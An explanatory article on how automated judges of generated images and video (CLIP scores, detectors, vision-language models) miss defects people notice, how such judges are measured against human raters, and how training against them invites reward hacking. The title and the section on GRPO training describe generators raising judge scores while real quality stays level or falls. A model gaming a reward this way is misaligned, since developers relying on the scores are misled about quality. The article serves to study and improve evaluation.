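# What automated judges of images and video fail to see, and how generators exploit it

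## What an automated judge receives and how its score is used

A generator is a model that produces images or video, usually from a text prompt. An automated judge is any model or formula that scores this output in place of a person. Judges now score most of it because generators produce far more than people could look at. Developers use the scores to compare generators, to discard bad outputs and, increasingly, to train new generators. A judge used in training is called a reward model, and training pushes the generator toward whatever scores well. These uses work only if the score drops when a viewer would object. A judge has a perceptual gap when it fails to detect a difference between two outputs that people reliably notice.

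In *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models*, Ashutosh, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored how realistic people look in generated video. They ran an ordinary object detector (software that draws boxes around things and attaches a confidence to each label) over the frames and used its confidence in the label "human" as the score. Extra limbs and impossible poses lower that confidence, so the method works rather well. But if the prompt asks for a backflip and the clip shows only the take-off, every frame contains a well-formed human and the clip can get a perfect score, even though anyone who asked for a backflip would reject it. The detector handles one frame at a time and never receives the prompt, so nothing in its input could reveal that the flip is missing.

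### Kinds of judge

Some long-standing metrics score a generator as a whole rather than individual clips. The Fréchet distances, one for images and one for video, pass a large set of generated samples and a set of real ones through a fixed network and measure how far apart the two sets of outputs are. A single clip with a third arm barely changes the result. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) add in *WorldJen*, a benchmark of video generators, that the video version favours realistic texture over plausible physics. Older formulas such as SSIM and PSNR compare a generated video with a real one pixel by pixel, so they need a real counterpart, and blurry frames can score well on them.

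CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made it possible to score a picture against a sentence. Its two networks, called encoders, turn an image and a text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the image, and the score measures that similarity. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as the usual check on whether a video matches its prompt, and a Fréchet distance as the usual check on realism. PickScore and the early versions of HPS start from the same kind of encoder and train it further on records of which image people preferred. These encoders often work on very small pictures. According to Inbasekar and colleagues, the popular benchmark VBench shrinks frames to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding them, which leaves 2.4% of the pixels in a 1080p frame.

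Detectors answer a narrower question, and the backflip reward shows how a detector's output becomes a single number:

$$\text{score} = \min_{t}\ \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+W}\ \max_{B}\ P(\text{human in box } B \text{ of frame } \tau)$$

In each frame, the formula takes the box most likely to contain a human. It adds those probabilities over a short window (W is 6 frames) and keeps the lowest sum in the clip. An average would let many good frames hide a few bad ones. Ashutosh and colleagues added a second term to deal with the missing flip. A language model splits the prompt into descriptions of five phases of the action, and an image-text encoder compares them with five evenly spaced frames. This term has half weight in the total score.

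Vision-language models (VLMs) are the most flexible judges. They take text together with images or video frames and answer in text. A developer can ask a VLM to rate one clip (single-answer scoring), choose the better of two (pairwise comparison), or answer a list of questions about one clip, then count or average the answers. Because the criteria are written in plain language, the same model can rate the lighting in one call and the friction under a horse's hooves in the next. How well it rates each one still depends on what its makers trained it to rate. *Think, then Score* (2026), which introduced the VLM-based video reward model *DeScore*, says that the model mainly checks faithfulness to the prompt and may do worse on implausible motion and visual artifacts.

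Large benchmarks mix these families. *WBENCH* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores interactive video generators on 22 sub-metrics, using tools including CLIP similarity between successive frames, a preference scorer, trackers, depth estimators and VLMs that answer questions about events.

### From video to score

One of the WBench judges rates "visual plausibility", and its settings are public, so we can trace a clip through the whole process. The judge is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open-weight VLM that Ying and colleagues fine-tuned on about 6,000 generated videos. Three annotators had rated each video from 1 to 5. An 8-second 1080p clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames of 2,073,600 pixels each.

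The pipeline first samples the video at two frames per second, so the model receives only 16 of its 192 frames. The sampled frames are half a second apart, long enough for a dropped ball to fall 1.2 metres.

Each frame is then shrunk to fit the setting's limit of 602,112 pixels, about 29% of the original, which makes it roughly 1,035 by 582. Together the two steps leave 2.4% of the clip's pixels. That figure overstates the loss for a slow scene, where neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but not for a small defect that lasts a few frames.

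The model's vision encoder then cuts each frame into small squares, called patches, and turns them into tokens, which are lists of numbers in the format the language model uses for pieces of words. If one token covers 32 by 32 pixels, a frame at the limit yields 588 tokens, and each token stands for a square about 59 pixels wide in the original, large enough to contain a hand in a wide shot. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *MotionInsight* that small defects such as distorted fingers are diluted at this stage among all the tokens of ordinary background. People, by contrast, tend to judge a clip by its worst spot. One of the paper's examples is a volleyball that bounces upward with nothing touching it, an error that occupies a tiny part of the picture but ruins the clip.

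Finally the model has to produce a number. The WBench prompt asks for one of five words: Perfect, Good, Fair, Poor or Bad. Ying and colleagues do not wait for the model to write one. They read the probability it assigns to each word as the next token, rescale the five so that they sum to one, and take the weighted average:

$$\hat{s} = 5p_{\text{Perfect}} + 4p_{\text{Good}} + 3p_{\text{Fair}} + 2p_{\text{Poor}} + p_{\text{Bad}}$$

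A clip with 60% on Good and 40% on Fair gets 3.6, and one with 95% on Good and 5% on Fair gets 3.95, although the most likely written answer for both is "Good". In May 2026 this judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with the annotators' averages. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a cruder version with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. It asks the model whether the clip shows good physics, tells it to answer 0 if not, and takes the raw strength of the token "1" as the reward.

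The alternative is to let the model write its score. In *WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark for robot video, the judge writes a reason of at most 45 words and then a 0 or a 1. In WorldJen, Gemini 3 Flash answers ten questions per quality dimension, each with a whole number from 1 to 5 and a short justification, and their average is the score. Written scores are coarser, but they come with a reason that a person can check. They also work with commercial models whose interfaces don't provide the probabilities.

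Frame budgets differ a good deal between judges, and even between questions put to the same judge. For the 192-frame clip, the published rules give:

| Judge model and date | What it scores | Sampling rule | Frames received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, May 2026 (Ying and colleagues) | Visual plausibility | 2 per second | 16 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-lite, May 2026 (Ying and colleagues) | Cause and effect, physics | 3 per second | 24 |
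| WorldPhyReward and general VLMs, November 2026 (*WorldPhy*) | Physical plausibility | 5 per second, up to 128 | 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, May 2026 (Inbasekar and colleagues) | Composition, lighting, prompt match | 32, evenly spaced | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, May 2026 (Inbasekar and colleagues) | Smoothness, flicker, physics | Every fifth of the first 60 | about 12 |

The last row may explain an odd result. One WorldJen prompt asks for a horse that goes from full gallop to a sliding halt. For inertia, Gemini 3 Flash gave 4.5 out of 5 to the clip from Wan 2.1 1.3B, which human voters ranked last of six generators overall, and 2.7 to the clip from Veo 3.1 Fast, which they ranked first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the same questions under the same sampling rule and gave 2.3 and 3.2. Inbasekar and colleagues suspect that Gemini over-rated the weaker clip, though they report no human score for its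 inertia. Sampling may also be a factor. The rule for physics covers only about the first two seconds of clips that last five to eight, and in the paper's own timeline the horse stops in the last third. If the software followed its rule here, neither model received frames showing the halt.

### What happens to the score

Ranking is the use least affected by a judge's errors. WorldJen ranks six generators by averaging 47,160 answers from Gemini 3 Flash over 300 clips, so one wrong answer has little effect. Uniform leniency also has little effect on the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about a point lower than Gemini 3 Flash on the 20 prompts that both judged, but it produced the same order. *WMEval* (2026) found that its VLM judge scored systematically higher than blinded human raters but ranked generators almost as they did, so it uses the scores only to compare models.

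Filtering is less forgiving of a judge's errors, because each clip is kept or rejected on its own score. Some developers generate several candidates and keep the one the judge scores highest. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) tests scorers this way, having each rank the same pool and using a random pick as the baseline. A judge can also choose the better and worse clips in a pair used as training data. When clips have to reach a pass mark, the results depend heavily on how lenient the judge is. *SPAR* (2026) used a reward to choose the best of three clips for each of 180 difficult physics prompts, then had two judges mark the chosen clips. AutoEval, a scorer released with the VideoPhy-2 benchmark in 2025, passed 17 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, in November 2026, passed 113. At least one of those pass rates must be far from the rate viewers would give.

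A judge's errors matter more in training, because the generator changes in response to the score. In GRPO, a common method, the generator makes a group of samples for one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ashutosh and colleagues used 24 videos per prompt. Uniform leniency cancels out here too, because it raises the average along with every score. Training does not penalize a defect that the judge misses, however often it appears. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) warns that reward models for images and video are especially prone to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays level or falls.

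Human ratings are the reference for all three uses because the defects at issue are the ones people notice. Ying and colleagues recruited 400 people to compare clips side by side and checked that their metrics ranked generators the same way. For *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory-procedure videos, four raters answered the same checklist as the VLM for every clip. For *X-World 1.6* (2026), which generates driving scenes, annotators mark where and when each anomaly occurs. Some of these marks help train its VLM judge, and others are held out to test it. Raters disagree with one another, so the reference is somewhat noisy.

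Human raters are slow and expensive, though. The WorldJen voting page locks its buttons for ten seconds per pair, so collecting its 2,696 human votes to compare six generators on 50 prompts took at least seven and a half hours. At ten seconds a clip, one person would need four minutes to rate one GRPO group of 24 clips, and training needs a new group for every prompt at every update. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers refine these systems after initial training, says that reliable supervision for anything that unfolds over time is scarce and expensive, which pushes developers toward learned judges despite their biases.

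The other attraction of automated judges is repeatability. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) defends using model judges without human raters partly because they can apply a fixed protocol repeatedly. Average scores are more repeatable than scores for single clips. When Inbasekar and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash twice over the same 300 videos, the overall mean went from 4.104 to 4.109, while a clip's score on a given dimension changed by 0.44 points on average. A generator in training receives these less repeatable individual scores, while a leaderboard uses the mean.

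## Failing to see a defect, and failing to act on it

When a judge gives full marks to a picture of a hand with six fingers, it may have missed the extra finger, or it may have detected it and given full marks anyway. A sharper image might help in the first case but would not help in the second.

### What counts as a perceptual gap

Two outputs form a perceptual gap for a judge if human raters who see both in full reliably say that one is worse, but the judge's reading of the feature that makes it worse is the same for both. The judge's reading is what it reports when asked directly about that feature, given exactly the frames and resolution it gets when scoring. The input has to match because a VLM that counts fingers correctly in a close-up may fail on the shrunken frame that its scoring pipeline delivers, so the same judge can have a gap in one set-up and not in another.

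Asking about both outputs also matters, because a judge can be right about one without being able to tell them apart. A judge that always answers "five" when asked about fingers is right about the normal hand, while one that agrees whenever a question suggests a sixth finger is right about the malformed hand.

Several other failures can look the same from outside:

| Failure | Do raters agree? | Does the judge report the defect when asked? | What happens to the score |
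|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual gap | Yes | No | The defect cannot lower it |
| Defect outweighed by text | Yes | Yes | Fluent or detailed text wins out |
| Defect named but not scored | Yes | Yes, even unprompted | The explanation mentions it, the number ignores it |
| Badly calibrated scale | Yes | Yes | The order is right, the numbers are off |
| Difference of taste | No | Either | No score would suit everyone |

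*Interaction Scaling* (2026) provides a very clear example of the gap. Its default VLM judge rates academic figures from a fixed-size screenshot, which crops anything that runs off the canvas. In July 2026 this judge rated 14 of 15 figures perfect, but a program that measures the layout directly found only 3 of them clean. The defects in the rest were outside the screenshot or too fine for the model to detect, and no change of prompt could recover the cropped ones. Strictly, this establishes only half of the definition, because a program found the defects rather than a group of readers.

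Errors in counting legs are harder to classify. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) asked five VLMs to count the legs of birds with three legs and mammals with five. The models were right 2.12% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was never right. They mostly gave the animal's usual number, which counts as a gap under the definition above, whatever the cause. The image encoder may have lost a bird's third leg, or the model may have encoded it and then answered from its knowledge that birds have two.

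A judge that gives an image full marks but answers "six fingers" when asked about the hand can see the defect. Because the question directs it to the hand, the answer doesn't prove that it examined the hand while scoring. But the image it received was clear enough for it to find the defect.

A judge can prefer an answer because of its text even when it is able to report the defect. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had VLMs choose between two written answers to a question about a picture. One question asks for the name of a park, which the picture doesn't show. The correct answer says so, while the other invents a name and says it appears on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model replies that the picture doesn't give the name when it is asked the question directly. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 points lower when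 the more informative answer was the wrong one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 41 points lower. Removing the picture lowered their accuracy by only one and two points. Both models were old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Zou and colleagues also had judges first correct both answers against the picture and then compare them with the corrected version. This raised accuracy by up to 9.8%, which would be hard to explain if the judges could not see the errors.

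Sometimes a judge mentions an error in its explanation but does not change the score. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that counting such mentions improved detection only marginally.

A badly calibrated scale is a separate problem. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges' marks out of five with human marks for answers about pictures. The judges often gave about 3 to answers that people marked 1, and they marked good answers too low. Only about a third of the marks matched exactly. Like uniform leniency, this harms pass/fail decisions more than rankings. However, the title somewhat overstates the judges' ability to rank, because the rank correlation with people was 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.29 for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B.

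As for taste, if raters split evenly over whether muted colours beat vivid ones, neither choice by the judge is an error of perception.

Scores alone do not allow this sorting. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that its VLM judge penalized unreadable text, glitches along boundaries and misaligned layouts in generated images less than people did. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that small open-weight VLMs often gave high scores to generated fantasy characters with little visual evidence to support them. Poor perception or plain leniency could explain either result, and only a direct question about the defect would tell. (The opposite mismatch, where a metric moves although nobody can see a change, is the perceptual null space, a term from *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) that *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) extends to video.)

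### Two modes of perceptual judgment bias

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a picture, a question and two written answers that were identical except that one got a visual detail wrong, such as a colour, a count or a position. They define perceptual judgment bias as scoring the wrong answer at least as high as the correct one.

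They then asked the judge about the picture directly. If it got that wrong too, they attributed the error to insufficient perception, which they call mode (a). If it answered correctly, they attributed the error to response anchoring, mode (b), in which the judge can read the picture but relies on the description in the answer it is grading.

| Judge, June 2026 | Correct | Mode (a): misperceives | Mode (b): perceives, then anchors |
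|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B (the same judge after their training) | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Only mode (a) is a failure of perception, so more than half of the untrained judges' errors were of another kind. The split probably overstates anchoring somewhat, because a direct question tells the judge where to look, which the grading task does not, and because a lucky guess moves an error from mode (a) to mode (b).

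When the wrong answer also contained bad reasoning, the judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy was well over ten percentage points lower when only the visual detail was wrong. A high score on an ordinary judging benchmark can therefore come largely from catching errors that a judge could find without looking.

To train judges against both failures, Park and colleagues built about 3,000 sets of three answers. In each set, the first answer is correct, the second has a false visual detail but keeps the sound reasoning, and the third has a false detail and bad reasoning. The judge has to rank them in that order. The second answer matters most, because a judge that rewards good prose will rank it level with the first or above it.

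Training uses GRPO, this time on the judge itself. The judge writes several verdicts on the same set, and each earns a reward:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{number of pairs in the wrong order}}{3}$$

The correct order scores 1, and a complete reversal or a verdict in the wrong format scores 0. No one has to label the answers, because the correct order follows from how the authors made them.

Anchoring errors fell by nearly half and misperceptions by less than a third. This is roughly as expected, because the training teaches the judge to use the picture but doesn't give it more pixels. The test used the same kind of edit as the training data, so the gains would probably be smaller on other kinds.

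The gains were modest on a benchmark of human ratings of ordinary answers. Flex-Judge's correlation with people rose from 0.404 to 0.466, and that of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking rose from 0.419 to 0.457. Much of this gain may not depend on the perceptual data. In a separate comparison, training Flex-Judge on ordinary preference pairs raised its correlation from 0.404 to 0.454. Pairs from the perceptual data gave 0.458, and ranking all three answers at once gave 0.476. On a plain average over 14 tasks, the trained Flex-Judge scores 0.350 and GPT-4o scores 0.439. The paper puts the trained judge on a par with GPT-4o, but it does so by comparing GPT-4o's plain average with a figure calculated differently.

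### Blindness or arbitration

Even a wrong answer to the direct question doesn't prove that the model missed the detail. It may have encoded a blue banana correctly and still answered "yellow". Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* that this is what usually happens. They argue that the image and the model's prior knowledge both influence the answer, and the prior sometimes outweighs the image.

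Researchers showed ten VLMs, the largest of them Qwen2-VL-72B, 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. For each picture, they compared the model's internal activations with those for the same object in its normal colour. The difference was about as large when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly (the ratio ran from 0.81 to 1.20). A simple classifier trained on the activations could also identify the colour from early layers, equally well in both cases. Across seven models, the success rate had a correlation of 0.85 with the margin of "blue" over "yellow" in the last layer, but only 0.20 with the strength of the encoding.

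In their causal experiment, they replaced the activations for the blue banana with those for a yellow one, and 60 to 84% of the answers switched to the usual colour. This confirms that the image activations drive the answer. But it isn't evidence that the model saw the blue, because a model that answers from what it sees would also switch if its image activations were replaced.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, leave open whether judges fail to see defects or see them and fail to act. As evidence of a failure to see, they cite the study of three-legged birds, in which models failed to detect an alteration even with the original beside it. As evidence of a failure to act, they cite *CounterCount* (2026), where models attended to the right region but underused it. They also cite *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026), which describes a failure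 "of control, not capability". Models in that study often wrote that they were checking the image again but then continued from their earlier text. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking fell from 88.8% to 34.1%, but an explicit instruction from the user brought models back to nearly their normal level, which an inability to see can't explain.

Models can also make the reverse mistake, describing the picture when asked about what is usual. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, using five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. Shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, the models often said blue, and their accuracy fell to between 18 and 56%. Answering from memory depended on a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Disabling 2.5 to 4.8% of the heads turned 68 to 96% of the correct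 from-memory answers into descriptions of the picture. The models had little trouble when asked directly about the picture ("what color is this strawberry here?").

The evidence favours arbitration for the colour of a whole object, but I would not extend that to fingers or flicker. Recolouring a banana changes a large part of the picture, whereas a sixth finger may be smaller than the area one token covers, and a model cannot arbitrate over a defect in a frame that sampling skips. Whether models more often fail to see a defect or fail to act on it probably depends on the defect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues note that their images are synthetic, and they tested models on answering questions, not on judging.

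### Testing a judge by editing the image

Khanbayov and Kurban ask what a tester can learn from verdicts alone. Their judge receives a picture and a short written argument about it that contains one false visual claim, for example that the tallest bar in a chart is blue. The tester edits the picture to make the claim true, leaves the text as it was, and checks whether the verdict changes. Because some verdicts change whenever the file does, the tester also re-encodes the original picture without altering its content. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is the difference between the two rates of change:

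$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Here Δ_flip is the share of verdicts that change after the real edit, and Δ_null is the share that change after the harmless edit. A judge that ignores the picture scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

A score near 0 can mean that the judge ignores pictures, or that it reads pictures in general but misses this particular edit. The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) helps distinguish the two cases. It uses only the unedited picture, and it is the share of cases in which the judge scores a correct argument above the one with the false claim. If the wording doesn't reveal which argument is correct, a judge that ignores the picture can't exceed 0.5.

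The two measures together give an estimate of the missed edits. Let π₁ be the share of original pictures in which the judge reads the detail correctly, and π₂ the same share for edited pictures. Only a correct reading of the original separates the two arguments, so GEDR = π₁. The verdict on the false claim changes only when the judge reads the edited detail correctly, so Δ_flip = π₂ and VGS = π₂ − Δ_null. Subtracting one from the other gives

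$$\underbrace{\pi_1 - \pi_2}_{\text{missed edits}} = (\text{GEDR} - \text{VGS}) - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

Gemini 3.5 Flash, tested on August 5, 2026, averaged 0.87 for detection and 0.70 for grounding over four datasets, a difference of 0.17. The harmless re-encoding changed about 0.03 of its verdicts, which leaves 0.14 for missed edits. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best grounding score of the nine judges in the main audit, and the other eight were older. On the two largest datasets, the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits whose detail it could read.

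These missed edits include ones that the judge perceived and then discounted, because "reading" in the proof means the value that the verdict uses. The identity therefore can't settle the arbitration dispute, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

The most striking false alarm came from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 22 questions about maps of US states. It detected the false claim every time (GEDR 1.00) but had a grounding score of 0.00. An auditor who saw only the grounding score would discard a judge that plainly uses the picture. The judge's raw scores fell after the edit, from an average of 8.2 to 6.5, but they rarely crossed the threshold that turned scores into verdicts. The identity has no term for this problem with the scale, so it wrongly implies that the judge missed every edit.

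This case breaks the identity's assumption that the picture affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading agrees with the claim. The identity also assumes that any randomness in the judge stays the same from one picture to the next, which the authors could not check for the commercial models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that the wording of the two arguments gives no hint of the correct verdict. Finally, it assumes that a judge that misreads the original never reads it as exactly the false value in the argument. This must fail when a detail has only two possible values, as in two of the four datasets, so the average of 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash is only approximate. On ChartQA, where this problem does not arise, the sum is 0.72 − 0.61 − 0.00 = 0.11.

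Two further results affect how far the method can be trusted. Khanbayov and Kurban predicted in writing that detection would be at least as high as grounding for a judge they had not yet queried, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, and it was on all four datasets. They also expected larger edits to a chart's bars to change more verdicts, but this did not happen for three of four judges. It should have happened if judges missed edits mainly because the edits were hard to see.

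All of these judges, like those of Park and colleagues, graded text about charts and images. A judge of generated pictures has no written answer to anchor on. It might anchor on the prompt instead, since a request for a hand holding a cup already suggests a normal hand, but neither study tests this. The editing method would be easy to apply to generated pictures. A researcher could remove a sixth finger, keep the prompt, and check both whether the score rises and whether the judge's count of the fingers changes.

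## Measuring agreement with human raters, and the raters' own limits

Most tests of automated judges are simpler than the editing method. Researchers collect ratings from people, run the judge on the same clips and report how well the two agree. Agreement can be high even when the judge misses every instance of one defect.

### What each measure hides

Suppose human raters and an automated judge both score 100 clips from 1 to 5, and the judge matches the raters exactly, except that it never detects a sixth finger.

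| Clips | Number | Raters' mark | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defect, attractive | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| No defect, plain | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Mild flicker | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Severe flicker | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Sixth finger, otherwise attractive | 4 | 1 | 5 |

If a mark of 3 or more counts as a pass, the common measures come out like this:

| Measure | All 100 clips | Sixth finger only |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | Undefined (the marks don't vary) |
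| Exact match | 96% | 0% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 92% | 0% |
| Missed-defect rate | 8% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.92 | 0 |

The overall figures look good because 48 of the 52 defective clips have flicker, which this judge handles perfectly.

Correlation measures whether the judge's marks rise and fall with the raters' marks. It stays the same if the judge adds a point to every mark, so it can't reveal uniform leniency. Correlation also depends on which clips are chosen. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026), which fits VLM judges to human ratings of physics, uses 300 videos spread evenly over the five rating levels. An even spread tends to give a higher correlation than a set in which nearly every clip deserves a 3 or a 4. Ties are a further problem for rank correlations. If 100 clips get marks from 1 to 5, at least 20 must share a mark, and Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond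 correlation* that statisticians disagree about how well these measures handle ties.

Exact match catches leniency, but it penalizes a 4 in place of a 5 as heavily as a 1 in place of a 5. If most clips deserve a 4, a judge that always answers "4" will score well.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same clip as the raters. The 92% above leaves out pairs the raters scored equally and counts a tie by the judge as an error. Guessing gives 50%, and a researcher can get a high figure by choosing pairs with obvious differences. The measure also can't reveal a defect that both clips share.

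The missed-defect rate, the share of defective clips that the judge passes, is the most direct measure of the problem, but a judge that fails every clip gets a perfect 0%. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) ran AutoEval, the VideoPhy-2 scorer, on footage of real experiments, and AutoEval gave real bouncing balls 0% for following physical rules. On a test made up only of defective clips, AutoEval would have seemed good at catching defects.

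Youden's J counts both kinds of error. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$J = \pi_R - \pi_G$$

where π_R is the share of real videos that the judge calls realistic, and π_G is the share of visibly defective generated videos that it calls realistic. (In the invented example, the clean clips take the place of real videos.) A judge that passes everything scores 0, and so does one that fails everything. The paper also records negative values as 0, which hides any judge that prefers the defective clips. That can happen too. AutoEval's figure for rule-following was 77.8% for real footage of one kind of pendulum and 82.8% for generated footage of it.

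Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why J is useful for comparing generators, although their own subject is language models. Suppose a share x of a generator's clips is defective. If the judge flags a share a of the defective clips and a share b of the sound ones, it reports a defect rate of

$$y = ax + b(1 - x)$$

If two generators' true rates differ by Δx, their reported rates differ by (a − b)Δx, where a − b is J. A judge with a J of 0.25 therefore shrinks a true difference of 20 percentage points to 5.

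When defects are rare, the worse judge can have the higher plain accuracy. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the acceptable responses, for a J of 0.61. Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%, for a J of 0.49, yet its accuracy is 90% and A's is 85%. A judge that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either, at 92%.

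J gives missed defects and false alarms equal weight, so a judge that mostly misses defects can have the same J as one that mostly raises false alarms. The scaling argument also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates for every generator, which is doubtful if one generator produces the defects that the judge misses. And a judge can have an overall J of 0.92 but a J of 0 for sixth fingers, so researchers need to calculate J separately for each defect. They can deliberately collect examples of rare defects, since J doesn't depend on how common a defect is. Four clips would be too few, because a judge that catches half of all sixth fingers would still miss all four one time in sixteen.

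### How reliable the raters are

All of these measures treat the human marks as correct, but raters make mistakes and disagree. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for rater error in their reward model. Their raters compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the difference is. The model's predicted share of raters choosing the better clip is therefore never above 95%, even for the clearest pair.

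Random error in the raters' marks also limits how well any judge can appear to do. If the average marks of two independent panels correlate at 0.81, a judge that matched the true consensus exactly would correlate with either panel at only about 0.9, the square root of 0.81.

Disagreement among raters can also make a mediocre judge look as good as a person. Elangovan and colleagues tested this with text questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by five people. On one dataset, Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the majority label was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.70, so the model seemed to have reached human level. But on the 58% of questions where all five people agreed, the model's agreement was only 0.83, and it gave a different answer 11% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because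 choosing unanimous questions guarantees that the raters agree perfectly, and a sixth person would also have dissented sometimes. The advice to report results separately for clear and disputed cases is still sound, and it applies to judges of images and video because a perceptual gap can only show up in the clear cases.

The same paper points out that agreement measures suit the random errors people make. But models tend to repeat the same error, so a judge that misses a sixth finger in one image will probably miss it in others.

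Screening raters reduces the noise. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers compare videos in which objects pass behind screens or hit barriers. The 20 who passed a qualifying test gave the same answer on 93.5% of repeated pairs and passed 90% of attention checks. But 361 comparisons were too few to rank the 14 generators precisely. The top two tied at 1,724 on an Elo scale (the rating system used in chess) and the third scored 1,680, but each score is uncertain by roughly 100 points either way, so a judge that ranked the third generator first would not clearly be wrong.

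Benchmarks with a single correct answer have a similar problem. Eight trained experts wrote questions and answers about video quality for *Q-Bench-Video* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), and at least three others reviewed each one. People who took the test scored 81.6% overall, and 82.7% on questions about flicker, shake and other faults over time. A judge that scores 80% on this test therefore does about as well as people.

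*Physion-Eval* uses a more elaborate procedure for physical errors. Its 90 annotators had science or engineering degrees and completed six training sessions. Two of them examined each video independently, and a senior annotator settled any disagreement. Annotators could play clips in slow motion and marked the time of each error to a tenth of a second. Zhang and colleagues still expect some noise because they regard judgements of physical realism as inherently subjective.

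Labels like these set a stricter standard than ordinary viewing. The paper doesn't directly compare slow-motion review with a single viewing, so it is unclear how many of the errors an audience would notice at normal speed. If a judge misses an error that people can find only in slow motion, it does worse than the expert on that error, but no worse than someone who watches the clip once.

### What people miss and software finds

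Studies of whether people can recognise generated video suggest how much raters overlook. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, showed volunteers muted five-second clips of people speaking in public. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the generated clips and recognised 76.0% of the real ones, which gives a J of 0.29. They could replay each clip up to ten times, but most decided within two viewings. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) also gave reviewers a sheet of 16 frames to consult, and they correctly identified about 60.3% of generated videos and 71.9% of real ones.

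Results varied greatly by generator in the public-speaking test. LTX 2.3, given the first frame of a real video to continue, fooled people almost completely. They flagged 25.2% of its clips as fake, compared with 24.0% of the real ones. Three automatic detectors did far better on the same generator. Their AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, was between 80% and 84%, where guessing gives 50%. Shykula and colleagues write that the traces these detectors use "are not the ones people can see".

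On clips from other generators, people did better than the detectors. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 50%. All nine had been trained on an older collection of face manipulations. Retraining one of them on clips from HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised its AUROC from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine, and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1, where people caught fewer than half of the fakes. So newer generators leave traces that a detector trained on suitable examples can find.

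Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, compared people and software on older material, namely faces from StyleGAN2 and face-swap videos from a 2020 dataset:

| Material | Who judged | Real ones recognised | Fakes caught | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face images | 2,203 students | 67% | 31% | −0.02 |
| Face images | ResNet-50 detector | 97% | 97% | 0.94 |
| Face videos | 1,901 students | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
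| Face videos | FaceForensics detector | 14% | 83% | −0.03 |

The students looking at images and the detector looking at videos were both 49% accurate, but the students accepted most fakes, while the detector rejected most real videos. The image result also provides little evidence about how well students spot malformed faces, because the researchers had already removed the images with visible artifacts.

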